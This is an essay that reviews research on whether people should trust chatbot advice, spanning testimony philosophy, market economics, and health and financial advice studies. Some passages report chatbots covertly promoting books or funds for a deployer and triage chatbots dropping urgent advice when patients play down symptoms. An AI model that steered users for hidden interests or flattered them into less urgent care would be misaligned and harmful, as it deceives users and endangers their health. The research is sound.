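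Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which three-year-olds already preferred informants who were kind and had been right before. They also discuss an experiment that suggests people are less careful. Participants read made-up statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, and were then told whether each was true or false. Those who were distracted while being told later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they believed whatever they heard until they had time to reject it. But the effect disappeared in a later experiment that used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father". People may be careless mainly about things that don't concern them, and most people would be concerned about a mole on their own arm.

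Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), doubts that vigilance does much to protect people from dishonesty. Research on lie detection shows that liars show few signs of lying and that listeners are bad at noticing them. In his view, people mostly end up with true beliefs because most speakers are honest. He accepts that deliberate checking works well, but people rarely do it because it takes effort.

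The book experiment fits Michaelian's account. Most shoppers never noticed that the chatbot was promoting certain books, though those who did notice could usually tell which ones. If he is right, chatbot users get good results mainly because a high share of the advice is honest, and only slightly because of their own judgement. Keeping advisers honest would then protect users more than telling them to be on guard. Sperber and colleagues could reply that speakers are honest partly because their listeners are watching for dishonesty.

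Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in a book that Harkness (2020) discusses, arguing that people are on the whole more likely to reject valuable messages than to accept false ones. His examples include vaccination and climate change. In experiments on news headlines, people have likewise been slightly more prone to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. This is hard to apply to chatbots, since about three-quarters of the people in the British advice trial said they had done what the chatbot suggested. Those people had asked for help with their own problems, whereas Mercier's examples are of unwelcome or counterintuitive messages. His claim may apply best when a chatbot tells someone something she doesn't want to hear.

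Harkness also describes a finding by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi that the most trusting participants in his experiments were the best at judging whom to trust. Harkness's explanation is that people learn to judge others by trusting them and sometimes getting hurt. The finding is a correlation, and people who judge others well may trust more because it is safer for them. But the explanation points to a drawback of blanket distrust that the model leaves out. Someone who ignores all advice can't improve her check by following some of it and seeing how it turns out.

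### Does a chatbot deserve the benefit of the doubt?

Philosophers have long argued over whether a listener should believe what a speaker tells her ("testimony") before she knows anything about the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main positions. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing what she hears. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that she may believe it unless she has a reason not to.

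Both views have trouble with some cases. A traveller in a foreign city who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer, although she knows nothing about him. Reductionism makes that hard to justify, and it seems to imply that small children shouldn't believe their parents. Non-reductionism appears to imply that someone may believe an anonymous blogger merely because there is no reason to doubt him. Some philosophers therefore combine the two, for example by requiring that the listener have modest reasons for belief and that the speaker actually be reliable.

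None of these positions supports rejecting all testimony. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) notes that even Hume thought reasoning from other people's reports "necessary to human life". The positions differ on how much trust a listener should start with, which matters most in someone's first few conversations with a chatbot.

Reid's argument for default trust does not easily apply to chatbots. As Sperber and colleagues summarise it, God gave people both a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others say. Nothing in a language model's training or its deployer's instructions guarantees that it will be disposed to tell the truth. Some philosophers also deny that AI systems have beliefs or intend to communicate anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who work at Google, set that dispute aside in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They adopt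 the view that a system's outputs can be justified if it reliably tracks the truth, whether or not it understands anything. They propose that trust in a system should depend on its demonstrated competence, on whether others can test its claims and show them to be false, and on whether its conduct respects the truth.

Most users trust chatbots by default. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people in ordinary conversation treat a chatbot as a source they can trust, and that conversational interfaces, first-person language and built-in ways of correcting and retracting statements encourage this. Some researchers and developers instead treat its answers as data to verify. The argument relies partly on readers examining their own habits, but it is consistent with the experiments on reliance.

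For a chatbot, the reductionists' demand for reasons seems the safer starting point, since the deployer's aims may be hidden. Users can often meet that demand. The woman might know that a public health service runs the chatbot, or that its earlier answers agreed with what her doctor told her. An objection to global reductionism applies equally to blanket suspicion. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that testimony is too mixed a category for that question to make sense, since people are reliable about the music they like and much less so about politics. "Fluent machine text" is just as mixed, so a judgment about all of it is a poor guide to any one answer.

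### How uniform discounting removes the reward for honesty

So far, we have treated the share of honest advice, h, as fixed. But deployers can react to how users treat their advice, which can change h. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of how this can go wrong, using the example of used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so all cars sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. The return on offering a good car therefore goes mostly to sellers as a group.

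In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer would pay one and a half times as much. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and buyers will pay only 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw too. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

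How readily people follow advice plays the role of its price. Suppose a deployer earns 1 whenever a user follows its advice, because she remains a customer. The deployer earns another 0.5 in commission if the advice she follows is misleading, and it spends 0.1 on each honest answer to get it right.

| How users respond | Honest advice they follow | Misleading advice they follow | Earnings per honest answer | Earnings per misleading answer |
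|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everything | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Follow half of everything | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Follow what passes the check | 80% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Distrust everything | 0% | 0% | −0.10 | 0 |

Deployers gain from being honest only when users follow honest advice sufficiently more often than misleading advice. Blanket suspicion and blanket trust both remove that difference. Since people in experiments mostly follow AI advice, too much trust is probably the bigger threat to honest deployers currently. Moving from blanket trust to blanket suspicion would not help them, because they would still gain nothing extra by being honest.

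In this example, h falls if most deployers care mainly about money and users can't tell which ones are honest. It won't fall to zero while some deployers are honest regardless. The public health service, for instance, doesn't need its chatbot to make a profit. But if h drops below the threshold, users who can't check the advice will be right to ignore everyone, including the health service, even if their suspicion was mistaken at first.

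### When reputation keeps advisers honest

Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, shows how suspicion can cause the dishonesty that justifies it. In his model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever benefits them most. Their partners know how the group has behaved but see an individual's record only imperfectly. If the group is mostly honest, people trust anyone with a clean record, so keeping one is worthwhile. In a corrupt group, even someone with a clean record meets suspicion, which "makes honesty a low-yield investment". The same group can therefore end up mostly honest or mostly corrupt.

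Tirole shows that a single period in which cheating is unusually tempting can leave a group permanently corrupt, because newcomers inherit the suspicion their elders earned and gain little from honesty. A short crackdown doesn't reverse this, since restoring trust takes several periods in a row without cheating. The published version, Tirole (1996), gives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. If a few deceptive chatbots gave all later ones a bad name, the spillover that Darke and Ritchie found in advertising could persist in the same way. Tirole's model depends on members staying long enough for old suspicion to reach the newcomers. Developers replace their AI models quickly, but that helps only if users don't see each new one as just more AI.

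A deployer's reputation can prevent the decline, but general suspicion weakens this protection by reducing what the deployer can lose by cheating. Suppose a deployer earns 1 each time a user follows its advice, the user has 50 more questions to ask, and misleading her once would earn it an extra 5. If she finds out, she leaves. If she follows all of its advice, her future questions are worth 50 to the deployer, so honesty is more profitable when her chance of discovering the deception is above 10%. If suspicion leads her to follow only one answer in five, they are worth 10, and the chance has to exceed 50%. If she follows one in ten, the deployer is no worse off for misleading her, even if she is certain to find out.

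Reputation therefore works if users can recognise a deployer they have used before, if they eventually learn whether its advice was good, and if the deployer could lose enough of their future business. Akerlof includes brand names among the institutions that help, since they let a disappointed customer punish a particular seller by going elsewhere.

A shared reputation can encourage honesty as well as weaken it. According to *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011), a common name, such as that of a region, can motivate producers too small to build a reputation alone to provide good quality, because it gives buyers more information about past quality. It also tempts each producer to rely on the others' efforts. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* identifies another advantage. A firm with an excellent reputation may be tempted to exploit it, but a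 group's reputation is never quite as good, so there is less to exploit. For chatbots, a company's size probably matters too. When people lose faith in AI advice, a company that supplies a large share of it suffers much of the damage, while a small firm that resells someone else's model suffers very little.

The hardest condition to meet is that users find out when they were given bad advice. If the skin clinic's chatbot sends the woman for a scan she doesn't need, the scan will come back clear, and she will probably feel grateful. If the insurer's chatbot tells her that the mole can wait, she may learn months later that it couldn't, or she may never connect what happened to the advice. Deployers therefore risk little by giving such advice, even when users know their names well.

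## Does distrust keep people from good health advice?

Experiments on how people respond to chatbots leave out anyone who refuses to use one. Surveys include these people, and they show that most people still don't use chatbots for health advice. Distrust may be keeping some of them away, but this harms them only if the chatbot's advice would have been better than whatever they do instead.

### Who asks, and who stays away

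The health policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March for *Use of AI For Health Information and Advice*. It found that 32% had asked a chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year. Of those who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

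*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar level of use. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, 34% used chatbots for health, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of the users said the information was not too helpful or not at all helpful.

Users don't fully trust the answers, though. Healthcare Dive reports an earlier Pew survey in which only 18% rated chatbots' health information as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called the tools very convenient. In a May 2026 KFF poll, 44% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. In KFF's 2024 poll, 56% said the same about chatbot information.

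*AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) describes a survey by the research organisation NORC in which a third of adults said that nothing would make them more confident in AI health information. That answer is very close to blanket suspicion, although people who give it to a pollster can still change their minds when they have a symptom.

Kikuchi and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how many people avoid using chatbots for health because of distrust. Chatbots are used for health by 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 45% of those who are equally excited and concerned, and 21% of those who are more concerned. Since the overall rate is 34%, the more concerned group must make up between 46% and 67% of adults. If they used chatbots for health at the same rate as the equally excited and concerned group,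 overall use would rise by 11 to 16 percentage points.

This estimate is probably too high. Concern about AI includes worries about jobs and privacy as well as doubts about advice. Older people and people with less education also use chatbots less, possibly for reasons other than distrust. Not using chatbots can also cause distrust, because people who have never tried one have had no good answers to reassure them.

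KFF found that 58% of people who asked a chatbot about physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who asked about mental health saw a professional. It is hard to say whether the others should have. A chatbot may have correctly told some of them that a cold would pass, while others may have needed an appointment they couldn't afford.

Evidence on whether users follow the advice is more limited. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 (48%) had followed the advice and 12 (19%) had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. In the AI Security Institute's trial, by contrast, 73% of people who discussed their health with a chatbot said they had followed its advice.

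With only 63 users, the margin of error on the share who followed the advice is about 12 percentage points either way. Suspicion is also an odd explanation for the pattern, since suspicious people should check more, not less. At least 21 of the 63 neither followed the advice nor checked it. They may have dismissed it, or asked out of curiosity and had nothing to follow. Yun and Bickmore also found that people's trust varied little between types of source.

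### The same advice under a different name

Researchers can isolate distrust by giving everyone the same advice and changing only who they think wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments that did this with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges in which patients asked about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, reflux disease and agoraphobia (fear of situations that are hard to escape). One group thought a physician had written the answers, another thought a chatbot had, and a third thought a physician had revised a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT 3.5 had actually written all the answers, and a physician had edited them.

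People who thought AI was involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, though no harder to understand. In the second experiment, with a representative British sample, they were also less willing to follow it, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.31, if you picked one person at random from the physician group and one from the AI group, the person from the physician group would be more willing to follow the advice about 59 times out of 100.

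Participants could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The label made no significant difference to how many did so: 19.3% saved the link to the physicians' service, 18.5% the link to the chatbot and 22.9% the link to the combined service. Saving a link doesn't commit anyone to following medical advice, but the result suggests that people who rate an AI answer lower may still want to use the tool.

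Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found the same kind of discount in July 2025 among 1,502 American adults. They attributed advice to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, and varied whether the advice matched common sense. For a patient with chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to go to the emergency room. The counterintuitive advice, to treat acid reflux, was correct because other details made a heart attack unlikely. The table gives average ratings across this case and one about diet and cholesterol.

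| | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient take it? (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| From a human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| From an AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| From ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Matches common sense | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Accurate but counterintuitive | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The AI label lowered the average rating of whether the patient should take the advice by about 0.15 points, or a twentieth of the scale. Counterintuitive advice lowered it by nearly twice as much, and by 0.41 points in the chest-pain case. The drop was about the same whether the advice came from the human nurse or from AI, so an unexpected answer puts people off more than the AI label does. The woman with the mole was told to see a doctor, an expected answer that most people would find easy to accept from either source.

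These results seem to conflict with the studies of political and conspiracy conversations, in which it made little difference whether people thought they were dealing with an AI, possibly because the human in the health experiments was a physician or a licensed nurse. Participants who read that a chatbot wrote the advice also learned that no professional had, and they may have reacted more to the lack of a professional than to the AI. Neither experiment included an unlicensed human adviser, which would have helped separate these two effects.

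Some evidence suggests that people distrust health advice because AI is involved. Reis and colleagues found that people rated AI advice no higher when a physician had revised it. In an experiment published in July 2025 as *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians who did or did not use AI. Those who read that the physician used it, even just for administration, rated the physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. Their average willingness to make an appointment was between 3.15 and 3.32 points, compared with 3.61 when AI was not mentioned. If patients behave as these participants answered, distrust of AI could also drive some patients away from human advisers who give sound advice.

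In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, another study from 2025, mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from expert advice, but rated an answer higher when they believed an expert had written it. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as in the study of phone advertisements, participants may have decided that the answers they liked came from the expert.

Doubting that a chatbot is competent is different from suspecting that it is trying to steer you, and only the second involves persuasion knowledge. *Can users trust AI doctors?* treats perceived honesty and perceived ability as separate influences on whether people intend to follow AI health advice. Landrum and colleagues measured similar judgments on seven-point scales. For competence, the AI nurse scored 4.82 and the human nurse 5.60. For benevolence, which covered trustworthiness, bias and telling the whole story,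 the AI nurse scored 4.76 and the human nurse 5.39. People therefore had some doubts about both the AI's skill and its good faith, but they rated both above the midpoint.

### Trusting answers that are wrong

People can rate an answer far too highly when they don't know who wrote it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where physicians answer patients, and had a language model answer them as well. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the researchers classed 44% of them as having low accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 people without medical expertise then evaluated answers from both sources. They guessed the source correctly about half the time, as they would by chance.

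Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the physicians' answers, and were similarly inclined to follow them. Yet they trusted accurate AI answers more when told a doctor had given them, so the same people can evidently distrust advice because it is labelled as AI and also overrate what an AI writes.

However, the "low accuracy" class included even answers that three physicians graded "maybe" and the fourth graded "yes", so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. The answers also came from an early model. In *But it sounded confident*, a study from July 2026, participants seemed able to tell accurate chatbot advice from inaccurate advice, but not consistently. They largely agreed with the accurate advice, while their reactions to inaccurate advice ranged from strong scepticism to notable agreement, depending on the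 scenario.

Misplaced trust matters most when a chatbot plays down an emergency. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department in more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, its recommendation was much more likely to change if the patient said friends or family thought the symptoms were minor, and the change was usually toward less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how researchers set up the test.

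*SIM-UT* (2026), which tested triage chatbots on simulated patients, found a similar weakness. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as reduced fetal movements at first, but tended to back down when the patient played down the symptoms. In an early version for Kenya, the chatbot stood by its urgent advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers changed the instructions and the software around the model, versions built on two different models did so in all nine. Satisfaction scores are unlikely to reveal this failure, because users tend to find an agreeable reply more trustworthy.

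Here a patient would benefit from doubting the chatbot's reassurance but not its warning. If the chatbot advises her to go to hospital, then drops that advice because she says she feels fine, she should give more weight to the original advice.

### Right answers that never reach the user

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised experiment that shows how much good advice can be lost for reasons other than distrust. Each of 1,298 British adults received up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines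 and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model given the full written scenario | 94.9% |
| Model at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Simulated patient after talking to the model | 60.7% |
| Participant after talking to the model | Below 34.5% |
| Participant without the chatbot | Roughly 47% (calculated from the reported odds) |

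The chatbots also failed to help people choose what to do. On their own, the models picked the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

In about three in ten cases, the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition, so distrust of its answer could not have caused the failure. In 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only seven of these added more later. Doctors deal with this problem by taking a history, but a person typing into a chatbot has to guess which details a doctor would ask about. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which, for 66 of 80 new patients, a referral letter and a history were enough for doctors to reach the diagnosis they eventually accepted.

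The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in nearly the same words. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. Suspicion could explain this, but so could difficulty choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. If participants had rejected the chatbot and relied on their own research, they should have done about as well as the control group, but they did worse.

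The transcripts contain signs of both trust and suspicion. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is closer to vigilance than to blanket suspicion. Bean and colleagues mention aversion to technology as a possible cause for others to investigate, but they can't say how much this aversion contributed because they did not vary how much people trusted the chatbot.

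The results from simulated patients give a loose upper limit on the effect of distrust. These patients were language models playing people with no medical knowledge, and they named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points more often than the real participants did. That gap includes the effects of forgetting, skimming, leaving things out and everything else real people do differently, as well as any distrust. Even this loose limit is uncertain, because the scenarios that the simulated patients did well on were not the ones that people did well on.

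Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now well out of date. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions, but they still depend on what users tell them, and Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores will automatically help real users. For the 2024 models, though, the result counts against the worry that distrust keeps people from good health advice. A person who refused to use the chatbot and looked at the health service's website instead would have been no worse off, and more likely to identify the condition.

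### From intention to vaccination

To find out whether distrust affects anyone's health, researchers need to follow people until they get a vaccine, take a test or go to hospital, rather than rely on ratings and made-up scenarios. Few trials of chatbots have done so.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children were eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical and other cancers, but had not received it, as far as the parents knew. On average, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. For at least three minutes, some parents read their government's leaflet and others talked with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to encourage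 vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for holding back. A control group received no message.

Immediately afterwards, the leaflet had raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with the control group. The chatbot had raised it by 0.48 in its usual style and by 0.33 when it kept its replies short and conversational. After 45 days, the chatbot's effect had disappeared and the leaflet's was modest. Neither had increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

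Parents probably didn't heavily discount the chatbot for being a machine trying to persuade them, since its usual style came so close to matching an official leaflet. Sehgal and colleagues also asked parents beforehand about their trust in AI and in health institutions, and report that none of the earlier beliefs they tested significantly changed the effect. The leaflet didn't increase vaccination either, so something other than distrust of AI must have kept parents who intended to vaccinate from doing it. They may have needed longer than 45 days, or an easier way to book.

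The trial provides rare data on people who dropped out. Of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot, 72 (11%) opened the survey but dropped out before reporting their intention, compared with 20 of the 649 other parents (3%). Some of the extra dropouts may have been suspicious of the chatbot, while others may have disliked typing or had technical problems. Even if suspicion explained the whole difference, it would account for about 8 parents in 100.

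Sehgal and colleagues mention two trials in China in which chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination and the completion of HIV self-tests. Those chatbots were rule-based or hybrid systems built into health services, not language models used for a few minutes. The services may have contributed more to the increases than the chatbots' messages did. The evidence on AI advice about other screening and about seeking urgent care comes from scenarios like the colonoscopy and chest-pain questions, in which participants judged what somebody else should do.

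### What suspicion costs, and whom

The survey and experimental figures suggest that distrust does more harm by keeping people from asking chatbots about their health than by making them dismiss the answers. Of 100 American adults, about 34 ask chatbots about their health. If the AI label makes a twentieth of them ignore advice they would have taken from a nurse, fewer than two people are affected. General concern about AI might keep another 11 to 16 from asking. Both estimates are crude, because ratings don't show what people would actually do, and people can be concerned about AI without being suspicious of its advice.

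Not everyone who avoids AI health advice loses something by doing so. Most have a doctor, a pharmacist or a search engine, and Bean and colleagues' control group managed without a chatbot. The people who lose are those whose alternative is to do nothing. KFF found that 19% of those who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost.

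Money also mattered in a survey of 5,660 adults that West Health and the polling company Gallup ran in late 2025. According to HealthDay, 14% of those who had recently used AI for health information said they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 18% said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

These people did ask a chatbot, but poorer adults overall are less likely to use one for health, at 28% compared with 48% of those with upper incomes in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey. Lack of regular access to care seems to reduce distrust a little, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without it. But need can make people more trusting without making them good judges of the advice they get. KFF also found that people who have no trusted provider are more likely to believe vaccine myths, as are those who use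 social media or AI for health information at least weekly. This doesn't show whether chatbots spread the myths or attract people who already believe them.

Suspicion of AI could also harm people who avoid doctors out of mistrust. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Those who agreed more strongly rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent. The correlation with the AI nurse's rated competence was weak (0.18), and they did not rate ChatGPT as more competent. Still, a health service's chatbot might persuade a few of these people to have a changing mole examined when a nurse could not.

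## What happens to financial advice and safety warnings that people distrust?

Suspicion is more justified in finance than in health, because sellers often pay the advisers. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites research in which insurance agents on commission recommended products that were strictly worse than others on offer. It also cites evidence that some advisers invest their own money in the costly products they recommend, so advisers can give bad advice sincerely.

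The harm often comes from fees that look small. If $10,000 grows by 6% a year, it becomes about $57,400 after 30 years, but only about $43,200 in a fund that charges one percentage point more. The customer loses about a quarter of her final savings and never receives a bill for it.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

The usual remedy is to make advisers disclose a conflict of interest, such as a commission, so that customers can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that this can backfire, because people generally discount biased advice too little even after a disclosure, and the disclosure can make the advice more biased. An adviser who has admitted the conflict may feel entitled to bias the advice further, which psychologists call moral licensing. He may also exaggerate to offset the discount he expects.

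Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and the seller's agent would normally say $330,000. If he expects buyers to knock off 10% once they know about his commission, he can say $367,000 instead. A buyer who knocks off only 5% then values the house at about $349,000, which is further from the truth than the $330,000 she would have believed if she hadn't known about the commission.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that disclosure can also make people follow advice they distrust. In the first of six experiments, they paired 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two prize lotteries after reading the full list of prizes and the adviser's recommendation. In a pilot study, 98% of people had preferred the same lottery, but most of the advisers could win something only if the chooser took the other one.

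When these advisers did not disclose their interest, 42% of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 76% when the advisers had to disclose it in writing. Choosers who read the disclosure were less likely to think that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

The prizes were mostly chocolate bars, soft drinks and small gift vouchers, so people gave up little by doing a stranger a favour. They would presumably be less willing to do so with their pensions. But people can also feel pressure to follow advice after a disclosure because turning it down can feel like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, which Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) call "insinuation anxiety". Disclosure can even raise trust, according to *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), because people may take an adviser's outside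 ties as a sign of expertise.

Some experiments find that disclosing conflicts of interest helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

The pressure to comply should be weaker with a chatbot. Sah and colleagues found that it eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later, and when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure. A chatbot user normally decides in private, with nobody to disappoint.

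### A chatbot that works for the bank

Greubel and colleagues tested disclosure with a chatbot in April and May 2026. Online participants first decided how much to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. One fund charged less for each purchase and the other had a lower management fee. For any given investment, one fund was better whichever way the index moved, but participants had to do arithmetic to work out which one.

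Some participants received no advice. Others talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. In one version, participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. A further group talked to a person who they knew would earn a commission for selling one of the funds.

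| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The researchers had expected the bank's interest to make people more sceptical, but it made no significant difference, whichever fund the chatbot promoted. Suspicion and the wish to help the bank's representative could have cancelled each other out, but the choices don't show that they did.

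The wording of the disclosure may also explain the result. Participants knew the bank had an interest, but not which fund would earn the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct. In the political campaign experiment, the disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for, and it roughly halved the chatbot's influence. The two tasks differ in many ways, but it makes sense that people can correct for a bias more easily when they know what the adviser wants.

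The chatbot did not make people better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. With no stated interest, it got 87% of participants to accept a good recommendation and 66% to accept a bad one, a d′ (a measure of how well people tell the two apart) of about 0.7. People relying only on the judgement of the group that got no advice would have agreed with 64% of good recommendations and 36% of bad ones, also a d′ of about 0.7. The quiz takers who faced Claude's arguments showed the same pattern.

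In this experiment, people would have been better off with the chatbot than without it only if it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time. The person on commission had less influence in both directions. A smaller group of self-described professional financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### The same advice from a person or a machine

The chatbot and the human advisers argued in their own words, so comparing them can't show whether people discount advice because it comes from AI. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, kept the advice identical. They showed 189 South Koreans with experience of investment funds a recommendation from either certified experts or a robo-adviser, software that gives automated investment advice. Participants trusted the robo-adviser slightly more (4.79 versus 4.44 out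 of 7) and were more inclined to rely on it (4.63 versus 4.12).

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the effect of the label on financial advice separately from the way the advice was written. They asked 285 American adults to rate advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt. Compared with no label, an AI label did not significantly change how people judged the message, its risks or how knowledgeable its source was. An expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable.

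The style of writing had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote ChatGPT's advice by hand in the styles of a financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Participants rated the AI style as less clear and less suited to the situation than the planner's style, by a third of a standard deviation. They also thought it more likely to mislead or cause financial harm, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

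This is some evidence that people give less weight to prose that sounds like a machine wrote it, although participants may have found the deliberately impersonal AI style less helpful. Either way, style is a poor guide to honesty, because a deployer can tell a chatbot to write like a financial planner.

People sometimes follow AI advice less than human advice when making their own choices. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues gave 130 customers of a German savings bank €100 for each of ten personal loans and let them decide whether to invest it. Each customer had a chance of receiving the real outcome of one decision. The advice came from either an AI model alone or a banker who had worked with it. On the four loans where both gave identical advice, customers' decisions matched the AI's advice 68% of the time and the banker's 79%.

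Yang and colleagues considered that customers might see the banker's involvement as a sales tactic, a possibility the persuasion knowledge model allows. Instead, it seems to have reassured them, especially about riskier loans. The experiment took place in bank branches in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so customers had much less experience with AI advice than they would today.

Results for financial advice are also mixed. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans who believed human analysts' forecasts more readily than forecasts involving AI. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, found the opposite in three experiments with 1,176 participants, who followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a professional's. But when participants could choose an adviser before seeing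 any advice, most chose the professional. As with health advice, distrust may do more to stop people from asking AI than to make them reject its answers.

People's average aversion to AI is small across subjects. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. If someone responding to a human were paired at random with someone responding to an AI, the first person would respond more favourably about 56 times in 100. A separate review of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need a personal touch. People could therefore be more receptive to a chatbot that forecasts share prices than to one that advises a couple on whether they can afford a child.

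People who follow advice only partly may still trust it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension pot among eleven products, then showed them either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. After seeing it, 81% changed their plans, and most of them moved towards the recommendation, but only about halfway. Choi and colleagues did not test human advice, but they cite older research showing that people also give too much weight to their own first judgement when another person advises them.

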